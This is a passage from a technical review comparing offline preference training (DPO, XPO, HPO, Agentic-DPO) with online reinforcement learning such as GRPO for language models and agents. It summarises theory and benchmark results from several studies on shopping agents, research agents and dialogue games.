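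Tang and colleagues found that offline policies classified 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at about 50% or below, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Training a policy to classify stored pairs more accurately is therefore a poor way to improve its answers. The researchers' preference models also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, so new samples eventually stop helping unless someone supplies new labels.

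The even split between the causes comes from one dataset and one small model, and Tang and colleagues also used models that were small for their time. How much each cause contributes in current systems is unknown.

### Deliberate exploration

Ordinary online DPO does not deliberately explore. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it can therefore fail even on a problem with only two possible outputs.

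Suppose the better answer earns a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, but the reference policy gives the better answer a probability of only 1 in 100,000. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the optimal policy would give it a probability above 99.9%. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and draws two answers per round, and both are almost always the worse one. A pair of identical answers has a margin of zero under any policy, so it produces no gradient. The chance that the better answer appears at least once in the first 1,000 rounds is only 2%.

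The general result is that, for a suitably bad reference policy, online DPO can remain clearly short of the optimum for as many as $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 6 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 134,000 when it is 0.01. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO. A small $\beta$ makes the problem worse because the optimal policy can then differ more from the reference policy and favour responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

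The remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The next policy minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_r)\big)+\alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big]$$

over all the rounds so far. The new term is smaller when the policy gives less probability to typical outputs of the reference policy, so it shifts probability towards outputs that the reference policy seldom writes.

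In the two-answer example, the first pair again consists of two copies of the worse answer. The DPO term is then the same for every policy, so the added term alone determines the next policy, which strongly favours the untried answer. The following round compares that answer with one from the reference policy. Training continues to favour the new answer if it is better and lowers its probability if it is worse.

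This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The algorithm acts as though untested options were good, then either receives a high reward or collects data that corrects its estimate. Optimism usually requires explicit estimates of reward and uncertainty, which are impractical for large models. XPO doesn't need them because DPO's implicit reward already contains an estimate of a prompt's value. When an output's reward is known, lowering the output's log-probability raises that estimate.

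Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the best policy found so far satisfies, leaving out smaller factors,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The constant $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best conceivable sampling distribution covers all these policies, whereas earlier guarantees depended on coverage by the reference policy. In the two-answer example, sampling both answers equally often gives a $C_{\text{cov}}$ of 2, while the corresponding constant for the reference policy is 100,000.

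The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and each update finds the true minimum of the loss, which the extra term makes harder to optimise. The environment must also be deterministic, for the same reason as in the multi-turn DPO loss, so the result covers text generation but not conversations with unpredictable users. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, is about 22,000 for a maximum reward of 5.

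Kim and colleagues prove that online DPO converges fast, but this begins only once a batch contains useful comparisons. XPO addresses the search for those comparisons.

Xie and colleagues ran only one test on a language model, and it was small. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with two answers per prompt and a fixed reference policy. The last row shows a model from earlier work that was trained on pairs made from the best and worst of eight answers.

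| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO leads iterative DPO by 2 to 3 points, but the researchers warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 or 4 points. Generating four times as many answers, without any exploration term, did better on two of the three tests. The experiment started from a model that could already write reasonable answers to most prompts, so it did not test the case where the theory predicts a large advantage.

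### Mixing stored and new data

Developers who draw new samples usually also have old preference pairs. Bose and colleagues add these to the XPO loop in an algorithm called HPO (distinct from HyPO, described earlier). In each round, HPO trains on all the new pairs collected so far and $\gamma$ pairs drawn at random from the stored dataset. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives XPO. A very large $\gamma$ keeps the policy close to the stored behaviour and hinders exploration.

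The benefit is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. Stored pairs may already determine some of these weights well. If $d_{\text{hyb}}$ directions remain poorly covered, HPO's error after $T$ new labels is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

In the worst case, the error of a purely online or purely offline method is at least of the order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of labels (new ones for online methods, stored ones for offline methods). If there are 100 features and the stored pairs leave 10 unresolved, HPO would need about a tenth as many new labels as a purely online method, ignoring constants. The stored pairs don't have to contain any good outputs, because a comparison between two bad answers still reduces the number of directions left to explore.

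If the stored data cover nothing useful, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ equals $d$ and the advantage disappears. The comparison is also between HPO's bound for a favourable dataset and the worst case for the other methods, so it does not show that HPO does better on every problem.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features, not on a language model. They gave HPO 500 stored pairs, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. HPO came closer to the optimum than the purely online and purely offline methods they tried, even when they counted the stored pairs toward its total.

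Kim and colleagues propose another hybrid, which chooses some comparisons before training so that together they give as much information as possible about the reward. In their linear model, this removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage, and two rounds are enough. Choosing comparisons this way requires a list of the features that determine the reward, and a developer training a chatbot does not have one.

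## Comparisons with environment interaction on agent tasks

Sampling a new answer to a mathematics problem takes only computing time, but sampling a new agent trajectory also requires a run in an environment, which may be slow or carry a fee for each request. Training on stored data therefore saves the most time and money on agent tasks. It is also riskiest there, because a trained agent can reach states that no stored trajectory contains.

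A controlled test of this trade-off would train copies of the same model, one with DPO and the other with online reinforcement learning, using the same tasks and feedback. Each experiment so far departs from this design in some way.

### Agentic-DPO and GRPO in a simulated shop

The closest comparison comes from Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*. They start from expert trajectories and turn each expert action into a preference pair:

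1. The model imitates the expert trajectories through SFT, and a frozen copy becomes the reference policy.
2. The current model, which they call the student, receives states from the expert trajectories and samples four possible next actions in each. The environment does not run, so these actions have no consequences.
3. A program discards samples that it cannot parse or that match the expert's action. From the rest, it keeps the one to which the student gives the highest probability.
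4. DPO trains the student to prefer the expert's action to its own.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for five rounds, with new samples from the latest student each time. Chen and Yuille call the method offline because it never runs the environment, but it redraws the rejected actions as semi-online training does. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker or reward model to score new answers when they refreshed their samples for mathematics and chat. Agentic-DPO has no scorer and assumes that the expert was right.

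Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp, and the expert looks up the account by name and postcode. The student's four samples are two identical lookups, a malformed command and a request for the customer's email address. The request becomes the rejected action, although it might have worked as well as the lookup. The Davinci-Tool method, described earlier, avoids many such errors by running both actions to the end of the task, but this requires far more interaction with the environment.

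Two actions can differ in format as well as substance, and DPO may then learn the format. Chen and Yuille therefore show the student the same decision in several forms. A tool call may appear in either of two layouts, and "find_user_id_by_name_zip" may be renamed "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" throughout the prompt and both actions. Another variation inserts a mistake and its correction into the history, so the student practises acting after an error.

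The loss adds an SFT term, the anchor, to DPO with a weight of 0.5. It also reduces beta for long actions:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{0.008}{\sqrt{\max\big(|a^+|,\,|a^-|\big)}}$$

where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the expert's and the student's actions. For an action of 100 tokens, this gives 0.0008, compared with the usual 0.1. DPO normally stops pushing once the margin is wide, but at this setting the gap in log-ratios would have to reach 2,500 before the weight on a pair fell to 0.12. In practice the push on the student's action hardly weakens, so the anchor has to provide most of the restraint.

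The main test was the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop over many turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three sizes of Qwen3.5. DFT is a variant of SFT that reweights the loss, and ETO is the method that pairs whole attempts.

| Method | Environment runs during training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
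| SFT with varied formats | None | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | None | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | To collect failures | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | At every update | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | None | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. At 9 billion parameters, the standard deviations were 2.5 points for GRPO and 3.5 for Agentic-DPO, so the 1.4-point difference between them is weak evidence that either method is better. The 3.1-point leads on the smaller models are more convincing because those runs varied less. ETO's result at 9 billion has a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which suggests that at least one run failed badly. On the two smaller models, ETO did clearly better than SFT.

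Plain SFT was a weak baseline. On the largest model, DFT closed 57% of the gap between SFT and Agentic-DPO without using rejected actions.

GRPO might also have performed better with larger groups than the four rollouts Chen and Yuille used. If every task were equally hard for an agent that succeeds 21.7% of the time, 38% of groups of four would have identical results and give GRPO no training signal, compared with 2% of groups of sixteen. Li and colleagues found PPO more robust than GRPO on multi-turn tasks, so a method that matches GRPO does not necessarily match the best available online method.

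The choice of tasks may have helped Agentic-DPO too. It was trained on expert trajectories released for τ-bench and tested on the benchmark's original tasks, but Chen and Yuille do not state whether the training and test tasks overlapped. If they did, Agentic-DPO might have benefited more than GRPO because it trains on each expert action, whereas GRPO learns from outcomes.

### Which parts of Agentic-DPO matter

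Chen and Yuille removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use. They also changed the test prompts, for example by renaming tools or adding irrelevant ones, to see whether the model had learned the decisions or only the format. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Qwen3.5-2B, original prompts | Qwen3.5-2B, changed prompts | Gemma3-4B, original prompts | Gemma3-4B, changed prompts |
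|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| Without initial SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the SFT anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Without varied formats | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |

Without initial SFT, the student wrote nothing the program could parse. Without the anchor, preference training left both models scoring about 10 points lower than they did after SFT with varied formats alone. This is consistent with the weak beta and resembles the failures of unlikelihood training and likelihood displacement described earlier. Varied formats added little on the original prompts but about 9 points on the changed ones.

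On this benchmark, SFT with varied formats accounted for most of the 2-billion-parameter model's improvement over its plain SFT score of 57.1. In the simulated shop, varied formats added only 2.1 points to the largest model's score, and the preference stage added 17.6. The preference stage therefore matters much more to the shop results, but the ablations do not cover the shop. They also do not include a run that continues the SFT term alone through the five rounds, which would show how much of the gain came from longer imitation.

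New samples from the student mattered less for larger models. The 2-billion-parameter model improved over several rounds before it began to overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Sampling more than two to four actions per state brought little further gain.

A separate test measured transfer to unfamiliar tools. The 9-billion-parameter model was trained on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, and then tested on the part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL that draws on real users' requests. SFT lowered its score from 56.1 to 51.5, while Agentic-DPO raised it slightly, to 57.2.

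Chen and Yuille measured the time per update on the shop tasks with the largest model. An Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long as an SFT update, while a GRPO update took 13.6 times as long because it required generating new multi-turn conversations. The total cost of a run also depends on the number of updates and the cost of obtaining expert trajectories, which already existed in this case.

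The researchers acknowledge that Agentic-DPO cannot discover states outside the expert trajectories, a limit it shares with other training on fixed data. The inserted mistakes help a little, but the agent always recovers from them immediately. The method therefore suits tasks whose important decisions already appear in the expert data. The 9-billion-parameter model still failed more than half the shop tasks, and the results do not show how many of those failures began in unfamiliar states.

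### The cost of OffSeeker's data

Searching the live web during training takes time and money. *OffSeeker* reports figures for an 8-billion-parameter research agent trained with GRPO for 50 updates, each using 128 tasks with eight attempts per task. Search fees came to about $350, at $1 per 1,000 searches, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs.

Search fees were probably not the largest expense. The run used between 1,070 and 1,600 processor-hours, so the fees added only 22 to 33 cents per processor-hour. They correspond to about 350,000 searches over 51,200 attempts, or about 7 per attempt. The same paper estimates fees of more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive, two other research agents, but it assumes 15 searches per task. If that means 15 per attempt, it is about twice the rate in the measured run.

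The comparison lists OffSeeker's cost as zero because it counts only searches during online training, but OffSeeker's data also came from the live web. Proprietary models with search tools produced most of the 33,000 trajectories for SFT, and the fine-tuned agent then attempted each of a set of additional tasks several times. A language model scored these attempts. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per task, so collecting 21,000 pairs takes at least about 21,000 attempts.

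The offline recipe therefore used around 54,000 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO run it was meant to avoid. The developers measured an average of 11.2 tool calls per question, so the SFT trajectories alone needed about 370,000 calls. Some of those calls read pages or ran code rather than searching, but the developers also paid for trajectories that they discarded for failing their checks.

Developers can reuse stored attempts. A second team can train on OffSeeker's published data without paying for any searches, and repeating a failed training run requires no new ones. The 50 GRPO updates were a short run, and any further online training would have needed more searches.

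### How much DPO added to OffSeeker

Most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions about the Chinese web, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.2 after SFT and 26.6 after DPO. An SFT model trained on only 2,000 trajectories scored 19.7. Similarly, more than 90% of Davinci-Tool's total gain came before DPO.

DPO improved OffSeeker's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, where 3.9 points is four of the text version's 103 questions. Test conditions can affect scores as much as DPO did. In a separate experiment on context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA with the longest context, compared with 51.5 in the main results.

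The *OffSeeker* paper lists scores for competing agents, some of them both before and after their last stage of training. The table gives the scores for BrowseComp-ZH.

| Agent | Last stage | After SFT | After the last stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-4B | DPO | 18.3 | 18.7 | +0.4 |
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 24.2 | 26.6 | +2.4 |
| OffSeeker-14B | DPO | 24.6 | 27.0 | +2.4 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 15.1 | −0.6 |
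| WebSailor-v2-30B-A3B | Online reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 44.1 | +15.8 |

WebSailor-v2 gained more than six times as much from online training as any version of OffSeeker gained from DPO. It also gained 8.1 points on GAIA and 10.9 on the English version of BrowseComp. DeepDive gained almost nothing on either version of BrowseComp. The agents differ in size, data and starting ability, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that online training sometimes produces much larger gains than OffSeeker's DPO stage.

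The developers' claim that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need" rests mainly on final scores. OffSeeker-8B scored 26.6, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, an older and larger agent trained online. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker and was trained with online reinforcement learning, led on three benchmarks, including BrowseComp-ZH with 31.8, and OffSeeker led on the other three.

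These comparisons support the narrower claim that a developer with tens of thousands of good trajectories can build a competitive small research agent without online training. They do not rule out that online training would have improved the agent further. The 50-update GRPO run could have tested this, because it also started from a fine-tuned model. The developers charted the agent's score during the run but left the resulting model out of their main results.

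### Dialogue games

*Playpen* (2025) compares training methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. It trains the model on seven conversational games, such as describing a word without using forbidden terms, and tests it on new rounds of those games and on eight other games. The game score is the percentage of games the model plays without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play. Two standard question sets measure general knowledge and reasoning.

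| Training | Trained games | Other games | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

Both forms of DPO made the fine-tuned model worse on every measure. GRPO did best on unfamiliar games and preserved general knowledge, but it was far behind SFT on the seven trained games. Applying GRPO after SFT removed about three-quarters of SFT's gain on those games, so a developer who cared only about them would have stopped after SFT.

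DPO did poorly partly because its preference pairs came from recorded games by many different models, so the rejected moves were often mistakes that Llama was unlikely to make. GRPO trained Llama on its own games. The two methods therefore differed in both the loss and the source of the outputs. The researchers suspect that likelihood displacement also contributed to DPO's result.

They also trained Llama-3.1-70B but left out GRPO because of its cost. At this size, SFT improved the scores on both sets of games. DPO on whole dialogues then cut the score on trained games from 53.6 to 36.9, while DPO on single turns cut it to 38.7.

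The LM Playschool Challenge, a 2026 competition on the same kind of games, produced further evidence with smaller models. In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Nan Li (2026) of Utrecht University (not the Li who compared twenty DPO variants) trained Qwen3.5-2B and gave an unusually full account of what failed. SFT on successful games raised the development score from 13.1 to 43.9, but the model still made simple errors in the word-guessing game Wordle, such as repeating a word that had just been rejected.

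Li built preference pairs for these errors without running the game. The chosen output was a real guess from a successful game, and a program made the rejected output by replacing that guess with the previous one or cutting it to four letters. Training on 1,905 of these pairs added 3.0 points in one evaluation and 1.5 in another. Three evaluations of a single set of weights had differed by up to 0.7 points, so this gain is probably real. Two later rounds of DPO, one on other errors and one on branches of the model's own games, each raised the score in one evaluation and lowered it in the other.

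DPO on whole dialogues lowered the score much more, to 12.4, which was below that of the untrained model. The model had started to introduce its moves with ordinary sentences, which broke the rules of several games. Using only the stronger models' dialogues as chosen outputs raised the score to 25.8, still far below the score from SFT alone.

Li also tried GRPO, but a software fault froze the model in the first run, so training changed none of its weights. The failure was easy to miss because the log showed 16.8 million trainable parameters and nonzero gradients. A corrected run on Wordle added 1.5 points, but it lasted only about 50 updates on one game, so it is weak evidence of what longer online training could do.

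The organisers tested all entries on the public games, hidden rounds of familiar games and hidden games of new kinds. The table shows the entries that started from Qwen3.5-2B. Huq and Madhyastha (2026) used several stages of SFT and no DPO in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*. The training listed for team DAIR's two entries is based on the entries' names.

| Entry | Training | Public games | Hidden, familiar | Hidden, new |
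|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 10.7 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Li | SFT and DPO | 38.9 | 41.2 | 7.9 |
| Huq and Madhyastha | SFT | 46.7 | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| DAIR sft-v1 | SFT | 46.0 | 46.6 | 15.6 |
| DAIR sft-dpo-v2 | SFT and DPO | 49.6 | 50.8 | 14.6 |

Better SFT improved scores more than Li's DPO stages did. But the best 2-billion-parameter entry on the first two tests, from DAIR, also used DPO, and it scored about 4 points higher than DAIR's SFT entry on each. On new kinds of games, it scored 1 point lower. This matches *Playpen*, where training on recorded games also transferred poorly, although the two DAIR entries may differ in more than the DPO stage.

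Huq and Madhyastha report that splitting successful games into single decisions raised their development score from 45.8 to 53.3, but the score was only 46.2 when all decisions had equal weight. Their weights mostly lay between 0.85 and 1, favouring short answers, and it is hard to see how such a small adjustment could add 7 points. Each result comes from one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

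In another collaborative game, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, trained speakers instead of players. Three speakers each see one side of a target structure and tell a builder which blocks to place. In each preference pair, the chosen output was the instruction the builder followed, and the rejected one was a weaker instruction from another speaker in the same turn. After training on 6,201 such pairs with preference losses, Qwen3.5-9B produced fewer failed moves and more correct ones than the untrained model. The researchers left PPO and GRPO to future work, so the experiment supports offline training but does not compare it with online reinforcement learning.

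### When the feedback differs as well

An online method can also do worse than DPO because its reward measures the wrong thing. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares how nine training recipes, all starting from one checkpoint, affect how well models use the information in a prompt. DPO produced the largest gains, and the models it trained scored close to the maximum on questions like those in its training pairs. GRPO produced small gains, although it improved the measure it was rewarded for.

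The DPO pairs directly contrasted the wanted behaviour with the unwanted one, whereas the GRPO reward measured things like whether the answer was correct. The result shows the value of feedback that matches the goal, but gives little reason to prefer offline training in general. Each task also called for a single answer, so exploring an environment could not have helped.

The order was reversed when both methods could train directly towards the target. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to work out the results of short arithmetic programs. DPO did considerably better than SFT, and GRPO did better still. The researchers suggest that GRPO's advantage came from learning on the model's own current outputs.

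Stored data can also help with software tasks, but the clearest recent example does not use DPO. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) applied a policy-gradient loss to 8,321 old submissions to programming exercises. Submissions that passed their tests received a reward of 1, and failures received between −0.1 and −1, depending on the error. The method compared each submission with three others for the same problem, much as GRPO compares rollouts, but it generated no new code and reran no tests.

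Training took between 35 minutes and 6.4 hours on one graphics processor. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the number solved at the first attempt rose by 48% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With longer training, performance collapsed for models in all three families. The smallest model peaked after four passes through the data and solved no problems by the seventh.

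Anand and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of stored tokens began to vary enormously before such collapses. Their loss may explain this, because it has no reference policy, clipping or fading weight and so keeps lowering the probability of failed programs however unlikely they already are. In online training, a program that the model no longer writes drops out of the data, but a fixed dataset includes it on every pass. DPO's weight was designed to limit this effect. The study trained none of these models online, so its results cannot be used to measure how much quality was lost to save time.

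In the older comparison of contrastive preference learning with PPO on robots, described earlier, online training had no consistent advantage. However, the offline method's labels came from an agent trained partly online.

### The place of DPO in current training recipes

Developers mostly use DPO as one stage among several. Olmo 3 is trained in all three stages that Lambert distinguishes, with DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its DPO stage improves the policy that online training starts from, so the two methods are not alternatives in this case.

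DPO can also be the main method for teaching general preferences. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a preference stage that used DPO on more than 200,000 pairs. The pairs covered conversation, Arabic, mathematics and following instructions, and some of the answers came from the model itself. The developers credit this stage with better instruction-following in Arabic and English. They also say DPO was a key stage of alignment for Qwen 3, Llama 4, Phi-4 and two other Arabic-centred families, though the list does not show what training came before or after DPO.

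Research agents are usually trained both offline and online. Of the eight other systems in *OffSeeker*'s comparison, six use both, one trains only offline and one only online. In several cases the offline part is SFT on trajectories from a stronger model rather than DPO. OffSeeker is unusual in using DPO as the final stage instead of online reinforcement learning, which its developers did to save money. MiroThinker, another agent in the comparison, has published versions with DPO in their names. The 8-billion-parameter one scored 13.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, about half of OffSeeker's score, so using DPO does not by itself determine how good such an agent will be.
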